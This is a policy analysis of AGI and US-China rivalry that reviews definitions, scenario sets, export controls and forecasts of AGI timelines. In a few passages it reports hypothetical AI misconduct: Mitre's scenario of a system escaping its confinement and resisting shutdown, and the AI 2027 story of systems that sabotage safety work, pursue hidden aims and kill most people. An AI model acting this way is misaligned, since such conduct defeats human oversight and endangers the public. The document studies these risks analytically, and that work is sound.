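# Policy analysis of artificial general intelligence and great-power competition

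## What AGI is and why governments study it as a question of power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as writing software, analysing intelligence reports or designing an experiment. Policy researchers study how its arrival, or even the expectation of it, would affect relations between powerful states, especially the United States and China. Their work draws on nuclear strategy, economics, international relations and computer science. These researchers do not know when AGI will arrive, exactly what it will be able to do, or whether the first state to have it would stay ahead for long.

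### Terms and definitions

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks (US official texts of 2026 write "super intelligence"). Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* requires it to do so in all fields. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay republished by the site Kritik Bakış, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman add that the system must be capable of recursive self-improvement.

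Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress may accelerate. If it does, a state that starts this process a few months before its rival could see its lead grow. The lead may stay small if a shortage of chips, electricity or experimental results slows the process.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Opinion has changed quickly on whether governments can use it as a lever. Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, wrote in *AI and Geopolitics* (2023) that computing power was widely available to companies of all sizes and that AI lacked obvious inputs to control. A little over two years later, Sullivan and Feldman treated control over chips, data centres and energy as what determines who can train and deploy the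 leading systems.

Authors differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, and the policy question changes with the threshold. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre, who heads RAND's division for global and emerging risks, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. His definition focuses on what a state could do with such a system but gives officials little help in recognising one. He and his colleague Joel Predd have since called the threshold unknown and perhaps unknowable.

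Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired that hearing, wrote a looser test into *S. 2604* (2025), a bill for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. The test covers systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" includes systems that have not yet reached human level, so the committee could start work before anyone declared that AGI existed. But it would probably also lead to disputes over whether today's systems already qualify. Congress avoided this problem in the defence authorisation act of December 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the act leaves AGI undefined, creates a similar committee and requires it to plan for systems more advanced than any that now exist, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI.

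A third approach sorts AGI by its owner and purpose. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) defines "low AGI" as a commercial product constrained by regulators, customers and public opinion, and "high AGI" as an instrument of state power that the military and intelligence services develop in secret. On this view, governments could agree on technical standards for the commercial kind and still race to develop the military kind, much as Russia and the European Union kept trading energy despite considerable strategic hostility. The two kinds are harder to separate in practice because, as Max acknowledges, civilian advances reach state programmes through staff who change jobs, reverse engineering and espionage.

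Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) did not share a definition of AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, because their editors at RAND and the University of Pennsylvania imposed none, but most of them gave AGI some ability to act on its own. If AGI could do that, governments would have to ask whether they could control their own AGI as well as whether they could outpace a rival's.

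### Deep uncertainty

Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how events lead to one another, how likely different outcomes are, or how good those outcomes would be. An insurer faces less uncertainty because past fires show roughly how often houses burn, but there is no such record for AGI. Analysts disagree about how research effort turns into capability, how likely AGI is in any given decade, and whether American dominance would be better than a balance between two AGI powers.

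In an interview with the podcast The Trajectory, Predd advised leaders to treat AGI as technically credible but deeply uncertain. Mitre and Predd defend planning on that basis in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, arguing that a government that assumes AGI will not arrive will have no ideas ready if it does. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly argues that optimists and sceptics should both be ready to adapt. This is a good argument for cheap preparation, such as contingency plans and better information, but a much weaker one for measures that are expensive or alarm a rival, because those do harm if AGI turns out to be far off.

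### Great-power competition

A great power is a state that others cannot easily coerce and whose choices shape the conditions weaker states live under. Great-power competition is the contest among such states for security, wealth and influence, and it always carries a risk of war. AGI matters to this competition because armies, laboratories and intelligence services depend on skilled people, who take decades to raise and train. A state with AGI and enough compute could expand its supply of skilled labor far faster.

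*The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) calls technology the central front in the rivalry between the United States and China, and includes semiconductors, biotechnology and clean energy as well as AI. The literature focuses mostly on these two countries because, according to Sullivan and Feldman, China is currently America's main competitor at the frontier. They add that their framework would need to change if others caught up.

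AGI is only part of the contest. RAND (2026) describes a pentathlon of five related races, including the development of AGI, the military use of AI and its adoption across the economy. In *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the contest is over influence on how societies think, work and make decisions, rather than a race for a single superweapon.

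### Five national security problems

In February 2025, Mitre and Predd published the most widely used list of what could go wrong, and Mitre presented it to the Senate the following month. He began by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI firm announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones, at the touch of a button.

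The example is a good one because it requires no robots or exotic weapons, only more of a skill that already matters. It also has a company act first, so the government learns of the capability at the same time as everyone else, including rivals. The example leaves out the chips and electricity that a million copies would need. The firm's supply of compute would limit how many could start work at once.

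Mitre's first worry is the wonder weapon, a capability that suddenly gives its owner a decisive military edge. He imagines a system that finds and exploits flaws in an enemy's networks so well that the victim of a single cyberattack could not retaliate with one of its own. Having a million programmers hunt for flaws could be one way to achieve this. Even then, a victim with nuclear weapons would have other ways to retaliate. Mitre said in a June 2025 talk that no such tool yet existed, according to a summary by SMA, the US defence research programme that hosted him (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025).

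Power could also shift more slowly, through many uses of AGI at once. Mitre expects AGI to affect how well armies can hide their own forces and find the enemy's, as well as the balance between precision and mass and between central and decentralised command. If easier analysis of satellite and sonar data made submarines easier to track, for example, a state that relied on hidden submarines would lose security without any fighting. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Mitre argues that adopting a technology has mattered more in the history of military innovation than inventing it. This fits poorly with the idea of a wonder weapon, because a lead of some months in the laboratory may be worth little if adoption decides the outcome.

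The concern extends to people outside government. Mitre describes AGI as a "malicious mentor" that takes a non-expert through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware. A group without a trained specialist could ask why its last attempt failed and get a usable answer. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, though AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, may lower the practical barriers too. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this danger, together with mass subversion, is more serious than an AGI-driven war between great powers.

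The fourth problem is that AGI might act independently. Pavel and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, and Mitre later described a specific scenario in which a system with advanced programming skills escapes the computers that confine it, operates across the internet and pursues aims its designers never intended. In the extreme case, it resists attempts to switch it off. A state could then be the first to develop AGI and still fail to control it.

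Instability can begin before AGI exists. If Chinese leaders believed an American laboratory was months away from a system that would neutralise their nuclear deterrent, they might attack its data centres, even if the belief were false. Mitre warns that perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology, and Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, likewise distinguishes what is technically possible from what leaders fear.

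In the talk that SMA summarised, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem may make another worse. A government that races to build a wonder weapon gives its rival a reason to do the same, and leaves itself less time to test whether it can control the system. Releasing powerful models widely speeds up adoption but also makes it easier for non-experts to develop weapons. Mitre gives no probabilities for the five problems, so a minister cannot use the list to decide which to fund first. He offered it to senators as a rubric for checking the National Defense Strategy, and it works better for that than as a plan. In the video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre asks the government to keep up with a technology it does not develop itself, to let military operators experiment with it, and to prepare for contingencies such as loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

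### From a few writers to defence legislation

Ten years earlier, the people studying the subject were mostly philosophers and technologists. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build such a machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. He was mainly concerned with how to control the machine, and he treated rivalry between states as something that could make developers careless.

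The public release of powerful chatbots led think tanks to study AGI. In November 2023, Pavel and colleagues still treated it as a distant threat, one of the later ones regulators should prepare for. The experts they consulted thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, a judgement that has since become one of the main points of dispute. RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative the next month. Six months later, in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States would have to treat it as a national security project to stay ahead of China. His essays brought the idea to a much larger audience.

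Other security institutions also took up the subject. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy forum. In Canada, a workshop of the Centre for International Governance Innovation concluded in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The act of December 2025 brought the term into American defence law, and the Pentagon's committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

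### Who pays for the research

RAND has produced a large share of this work. Its *How We're Funded* reports revenue of 469.7 million dollars for the 2025 financial year. The Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies supplied about 185 million of that, or 39 per cent. About 91 million came from contributions and foundations.

The AGI work has a different mix of funding. Research at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* is independently initiated, meaning that no client commissions it. RAND pays for it with income from its operations and gifts from philanthropists. The donors that RAND named in 2025 included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of them have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*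 entry lists a grant of 10.5 million dollars in October 2023 under potential risks from advanced AI, including for a training programme and a centre for China studies. Its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* entry lists another 6 million dollars for the centre that then housed the AGI initiative. Good Ventures dates that gift to August 2024.

RAND says that donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and nothing in these records contradicts that. But funding can still affect which questions researchers study, because donors who fear advanced AI are more likely to pay for studies that take AGI seriously than for studies of why it may never come. RAND's guiding question, how the US government should respond, also presents the issue from the US government's perspective from the start. So when several reports from the same circle agree that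 AGI deserves urgent planning, that is weak evidence that AGI is near.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI has no clear definition, that its promises lie too far ahead to check, and that investors and firms profit from the vagueness. He draws on statements and documents by AGI's promoters. These can show who gains from a forecast, but whether the forecast is right is a technical question that the promoters' motives do not settle.

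### Four disputed assumptions

Advice about AGI and great-power rivalry depends on four disputed assumptions. Sullivan and Feldman use questions close to the first three to build a matrix of eight possible worlds, and they treat the fourth largely as a consequence of the others.

1. How capable will AI become, and how soon? Progress may run on to superintelligence. It may also level off for a long period at systems that excel in mathematics or coding and struggle with judgement or physical work.
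2. How easy is catch-up? A rival can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or train a weaker model on its outputs, a method known as distillation. If the frontier depends on chips, data and experienced staff, a copied model takes the rival only part of the way.
3. Is China racing? Beijing may be spending heavily to reach the frontier first, or it may be putting adoption ahead of invention and counting on imitation later. A government that expects cheap catch-up has less reason to race, so American policy on chips could itself change the answer.
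4. Is a lead decisive? Sullivan and Feldman allow that with superintelligence even a narrow lead could be. Fearon answers that a nuclear-armed state could still destroy an attacker that was far ahead in AI, and the case for an all-out American programme depends heavily on which of them is right.

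## Scenario studies of a world with AGI

Analysts who cannot determine how capable AI will become, or whether China is racing to build it, can still work out what each answer would mean for policy. They do this by writing scenarios, which describe possible futures without predicting which one will happen. A government can test a plan against several scenarios to learn which assumptions the plan depends on before spending money on it.

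### How analysts build a scenario set

Scenario writers list the factors that could shape the outcome, then pick the few that are most important and most uncertain. They include important but well-known factors, such as the current locations of advanced chip factories, in every scenario as background. They give each uncertain factor two or more values, combine the values, and drop the combinations that make little sense or add little. They then describe the remaining scenarios and ask what a given policy would do in each.

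On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day scenario exercise in Ottawa with about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report on the exercise by Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, combines three variables to produce 30 possible futures set in 2030. AI capabilities could follow five paths, from a stall near today's level to superintelligence. People could either control the most advanced systems reliably or not. The frontier could have many developers, two close rivals or a single leader.

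The organisers chose five of the 30 futures. In "AI Stall", systems are only slightly better than those of 2026, though far more people use them. In "Precarious Precipice", AI outperforms people on many tasks done at a computer but still lacks a few abilities that AGI would need. The other three futures have artificial superintelligence (ASI). In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors each control an ASI. In "Hyperpower", a single actor controls ASI, and in "Rogue ASI", nobody does.

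The advice differs considerably between scenarios. If AI stalls, governments should spread existing tools through the economy and strengthen their defences against cyberattack. In the precipice scenario, a country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its competitors, while one that adopts it too quickly relies on software that may fail in critical systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any country could keep to a moderate pace unless its rivals accepted similar limits. Only prevention would help against a rogue superintelligence. Workshop proposals included a worldwide ban on developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

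Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They also left out AGI as a separate stage, since they expect many fast copies of an AGI to produce superintelligence almost at once. This forecast is disputed. If the step from AGI to superintelligence took ten years, the five scenarios would leave out that whole period, when governments would have to live with AGI and its effects on the balance of power.

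The Canadian government has continued to use the method. Its foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, supplied facilitators for two of the workshop's discussion groups and later published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026), as tools for questioning assumptions. In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis' commentary *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cited the Ottawa exercise as a reason to prepare. The exercise has therefore had some influence on debate, but influence on budgets or laws is much harder to show.

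### RAND's eight futures

The best-known set of scenarios on AGI and world power is in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and assumes that it is possible and will transform the world. It draws on assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which planners list what must be true for a plan to work and then choose signposts, which are observable events that would show that an assumption is failing.

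The team read the literature, drafted some scenarios and then interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. Each interviewee reviewed the drafts and said which future seemed most likely, which was preferable and what was missing. Many said that the degree to which AGI development was centralised would be important. They also disliked a simple choice between the United States "winning" and "losing". The team therefore used two levels of centralisation and four possible outcomes.

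| | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The interviewees commented on early drafts and never saw the final eight futures. Their answers explain how the authors chose the two dimensions, but they do not show that experts find these futures plausible. The authors looked for high-impact futures, including unlikely ones, and assigned them no probabilities.

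In "Cold War 2", the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGI, although each has tried to deny the other the research and resources to build it. The authors measure power against each side's position before AGI, when the United States had a clear economic and military edge, so they count this as a gain for US adversaries. The two powers compete to make other countries dependent on their systems. Both deploy autonomous drones, ships and submarines, and tension over Taiwan and the South China Sea raises the risk that an unintended clash becomes a war.

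The second Cold War scenario depends on AGI staying so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, and on China getting enough chips and power to keep up. If AGI became cheap, companies, criminals and armed groups would have it too, and the likely result would be closer to "The Wild Frontier". If efforts to deny China these resources worked, the United States would pull ahead. Officials who fear a second Cold War should therefore watch the cost of training and China's supply of chips. Pavel and colleagues also suggest more openness about AGI development and Track Two talks, which are meetings between experts who do not formally represent their governments.

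"The New '90s" is named after the decade when the United States had no equal. American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, which takes direct control of development because AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Foreign rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. The gap might be due to export controls, tight security at American laboratories, or the failure of other countries to find a technical route that needs less compute. Faster research in materials, biology and manufacturing then adds to American wealth and military strength.

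For this to happen, the United States must depend far less on other countries than it does in the coalition scenario, the systems must do what their operators intend, AGI must not weaken the government that controls it, and rivals must be unable to challenge the result. Pavel and colleagues concede that the historical analogies are weaker here than for their other cases.

"Mushroom Cloud Computing" begins in much the same way, with a growing American lead, but Chinese leaders fear falling behind for good and take radical action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. The two futures differ in how Beijing reacts. RAND's two dimensions do not explain which reaction would occur, so the reader has to judge that separately.

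"The Corked Bottle" begins when an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitoring. The United States and China both sign but secretly continue development at a slower pace. Because verification is patchy, neither can be sure what the other is doing. The scenario presents this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be safer if both complied but gains by cheating whatever the other does.

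The treaty works partly because AGI remains hard to build, so there are few developers to watch. It also depends on the accident happening early enough that development can still be restrained. In the draft that interviewees saw, development stopped because the risks looked too great. In the final version, both powers cheat, which fits the doubts many interviewees expressed about international governance. Development therefore only slows, which makes the heading "development halts" rather misleading.

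Pavel and colleagues say they make no specific recommendations from the assumptions, but their conclusion calls investment in American AI leadership a foundation across several favourable scenarios. This is weaker support for the investment than it sounds, because in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" the American lead alarms China, so the same investment could contribute to the worst outcome in the set.

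### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

RAND's second dimension is the outcome, meaning who ends up with more power, so each scenario needs its own account of how that outcome came about. The matrix that Sullivan and Feldman published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 avoids this difficulty by using only conditions: whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off ("bounded" progress), whether catching up is easy or hard, and whether China is racing. Two answers to each give eight worlds, and the reader then works out what the United States should do in each.

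| World | AI progress | Catch-up | China | Main task for Washington | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first | Tighten as far as enforcement allows |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a large lead in a way that others trust | No specific advice |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience | Buy time, or useless if China has its own chips |
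| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences | No specific advice |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and spread AI early | Slow China without hindering deployment abroad |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into prosperity | No specific advice |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China's | Less benefit, and possible harm |
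| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the default abroad | No specific advice |

A policymaker should start with the world that seems most likely and check that a proposal makes sense there. The next step is to test the proposal in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if they seem improbable. The last is to identify which policies work in several worlds, which ones a government can reverse, and which would do damage if the starting guess were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman want the National Security Council to run these tests and the intelligence agencies to watch for signs of change, such as faster copying of new models or a shift in Chinese investment. They do not assign probabilities to the eight worlds or numerical scores to the policies.

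### Chip export controls in different worlds

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Analysts dispute how much this has slowed Chinese developers so far. Whatever the effect to date, the controls would be much more useful in some AGI scenarios than in others.

Export controls help most in World One, where compute is hard to replace, China wants it for the race to superintelligence, and a small delay could decide who wins that race. Sullivan and Feldman would extend the controls to every layer of the semiconductor supply chain and coordinate with allies to stop evasion. In World Five the controls still slow China, but the stakes are lower and foreign markets matter more. If the rules also made it hard to build data centres in friendly countries, the United States could lose customers to cheaper Chinese systems.

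World Three is harder to judge because the value of the controls depends on why catch-up is easy. If China has developed its own good chips, American restrictions achieve almost nothing. If it catches up through theft or distillation, it still needs hardware to run what it has copied, and a shortage of chips can give the United States some time. Washington would have to use that time, for example to protect its power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks.

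In World Seven, the controls may backfire. AI progress has levelled off and copying is easy, so countries gain influence by getting their systems used around the world. China can work around the controls, while the United States may lose ground in spreading its technology. Sullivan and Feldman limit this warning to some extreme cases and do not estimate how much business American firms would lose.

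The authors give export controls no particular role in the four worlds where China is not racing. Controls may matter less when Beijing is not trying to train the largest models, but keeping them in place would work as insurance in World Two. The authors expect China to start racing almost overnight in that world if the United States reached superintelligence, and a country cannot assemble a large stock of advanced chips that quickly.

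RAND's scenarios include a more serious way for export controls to fail. In "The New '90s", the controls may help to keep China behind, and in "Cold War 2", China builds equivalent AGI despite attempts to deny it the technology. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", being denied chips is one of the grievances that push Beijing towards force. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor under American economic pressure, but note that today's China has nuclear weapons and much closer ties to the world economy. A test based only on market share and the speed of Chinese research would not account for this danger.

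The controls can also affect which scenario occurs by changing how easily China can catch up, as well as whether Beijing decides to race. Tighter controls make catching up harder at first, but over time they may push China to develop its own chips, which would make catching up easier. A future president could lift the controls quickly, but China would still have the chip industry it built in response.

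### AI 2027, a single detailed story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach, following one path in great detail and splitting only near the end. Kokotajlo had earlier written a blog post forecasting the world up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, and after leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, so its praise for the earlier forecast comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*.

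In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland retold the scenario's plot. An American company, "OpenBrain", uses AI to speed up its own research, and by early 2027 its systems have almost fully automated coding. China steals the weights of the leading model and closes most of the gap. Recursive self-improvement then takes OpenBrain from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Researchers notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety work, and an employee leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company staff then votes on whether to slow down, with China only months behind.

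In the ending the authors thought more likely, the committee votes to continue. Governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI, partly because each country fears that a rival will do so first. The United States and China eventually agree to replace their systems with a shared one supposed to serve both. Both countries' systems have been pursuing aims of their own, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and moves to a safer design, which works, although nobody had time to be sure that it would.

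In Sullivan and Feldman's terms, this story lies somewhere between World One and World Three, because theft brings China close without making it equal. A minister can learn from a matrix that model weights need protection, but the story adds sequence and timing. Protection fails a few months before a decision about safety, and the stolen weights become the reason not to slow down.

The writers tried for a while to give the story a good ending in which solving the safety problem took much longer than two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they could not make the necessary behaviour by governments seem realistic. This is evidence only of what five well-informed writers could imagine, and others might find a path they missed. Still, it points to a specific gap in current plans, namely how rivals would keep to a long slowdown.

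*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so its authors can check its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with events up to the end of 2025. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The scenario's predictions varied more in accuracy than the average suggests. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion. AI sped up AI research less than predicted, and the rest of the plot depends on that speed-up.

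The result also depends on the averaging method. Weighting all predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, because seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute and would otherwise dominate. One figure for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete is either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the graph they originally published contained an error.

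If the slower pace continued, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff shifts the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project published a further update to its forecasts in April 2026.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, although they published the individual predictions so that others could repeat the exercise. The larger limitation is that the grading covers only 2025, when nothing very dramatic happens in the scenario, so it cannot confirm the theft, the vote or the hidden aims. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other firms, but the grading found a lead of no more than two months among the top American companies. If that continued, a committee that slowed down one company would achieve little unless the others slowed down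 too.

### Objections to scenario methods

Questions with only two answers leave out middle cases. China might fund a few large training runs while putting most of its effort into adoption, and catching up might take nine months, which is neither easy nor hard. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each axis is a spectrum and answer that planners can think in probabilities. In their view, partial Chinese investment raises the odds that China follows closely or unexpectedly closes the gap. This helps with judging risk, but it does not always produce the right policy. A nine-month lead may call for an intense effort to use it, and a planner would not find that by averaging the advice for a permanent lead with the advice for no lead.

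Giving the axes more values would capture more of these cases, but it would also produce more futures to choose from. The Ottawa organisers used five levels of capability, got 30 futures and discarded 25 of them. They chose the remaining five in large part by what they preferred to discuss, although the axes were supposed to determine the selection.

Authors also decide which uncertainties become axes. Whether people can control advanced AI is one of the three variables in Ottawa. In the Foreign Affairs matrix, loss of control is a danger to manage within some of the eight worlds, so a reader could fill in all eight without asking what happens if the United States wins the race and loses control of its own system. Sullivan and Feldman expect to redraw the matrix as evidence comes in, and they suggest adding an axis for beneficial or dangerous superintelligence once superintelligence is clearly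 within reach. That seems late for a question that affects whether to race at all.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They interviewed mainly AI experts and warn that the scenarios may overstate technical factors and repeat the experts' blind spots. Because the interviewers presented drafts, they probably also steered the conversation towards futures they already had in mind.

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to come true. If a plot had five independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, the whole plot would have a chance of about 17 per cent. Yet readers often find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable a break in relations between Washington and Moscow was, and another group how probable it was that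 the break would happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability.

*AI 2027* is written as a scenario partly to hold readers' attention. Co-author Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument and that more people read it to the end. He also said that many of the details were individually unlikely. The team put the chance of AI developing the particular aims in the scenario at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and wrote two endings partly so that readers would not think them too confident. The title undermines that caution by drawing attention to 2027, which was co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the writing began but which he already thought somewhat early by the time of publication.

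Lifland's best reply is that a story made up only of likely events would also mislead. If every month has a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely account of any single month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. He thinks the team probably should have included more surprises. RAND's authors cite a related warning from the strategist Thomas Schelling that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. Vivid scenarios can correct that habit if readers also get the authors' probabilities.

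Most of the scenario sets also take the American point of view. RAND's columns sort futures by whether the United States gains or loses, and Sullivan and Feldman begin by defining American success. One axis of their matrix is whether China is racing, but Chinese planners face the same uncertainties and could draw up a matrix with American behaviour as an axis. RAND considered a further outcome, in which the United States and China both gain at the expense of everyone else. This might be the most important outcome for India or Brazil, but RAND included it in the first two columns because joint gains usually favour one side.

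Scenario sets from elsewhere address different questions. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, includes a scenario in which progress plateaus and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. It gives every scenario two endings so that policymakers can see what their decisions might change. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments that do not lead in AI to prepare the foundations of agreements that the United States and China could join later. Canada or the European Union could begin that work without knowing which scenario will occur.

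## Forecasts of when AGI might arrive

Scenarios can help a government decide what to do if AGI arrives, but it needs forecasts to judge which measures it could finish in time. Analysts have three kinds of evidence about when AGI might arrive. Expert surveys show what informed people believe, although nobody has a record of dating a technology like AGI correctly. Extrapolation extends a measured trend, so the result depends on whether the trend continues and which point on it counts as AGI. Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone who signs up and score them once the answer is known. These predictions change faster than survey results when there is news, but nobody can score the ones about AGI yet.

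### Expert surveys

The largest survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50 per cent date was 2060.

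Researchers also estimated when every occupation could be fully automated. They gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2116, 69 years after their equivalent date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably fill every job, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that respondents reacted strongly to the wording of the questions. They also answered before AI agents could program for hours on their own.

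The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives more recent figures, from a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May. At least 264 experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting, took part. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

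The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039, though group medians do not combine exactly. A planner who treats 2050 as the date by which AGI is as likely as not to arrive therefore ignores the chance that it does not arrive this century.

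The superforecasters' record in geopolitics may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This weakens the case for dismissing company forecasts as hype, although more accurate forecasts of AI progress over 18 months do not show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

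Those timelines have become much shorter. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reported in November that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. Both men can see unreleased systems and work for a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology seriously.

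### METR's time horizon

The trend forecasters use most comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

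METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow elevenfold in two years. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean almost 300-fold growth in two years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used doubling times between these two, four months for Daniel Kokotajlo and four and a half for Eli Lifland.

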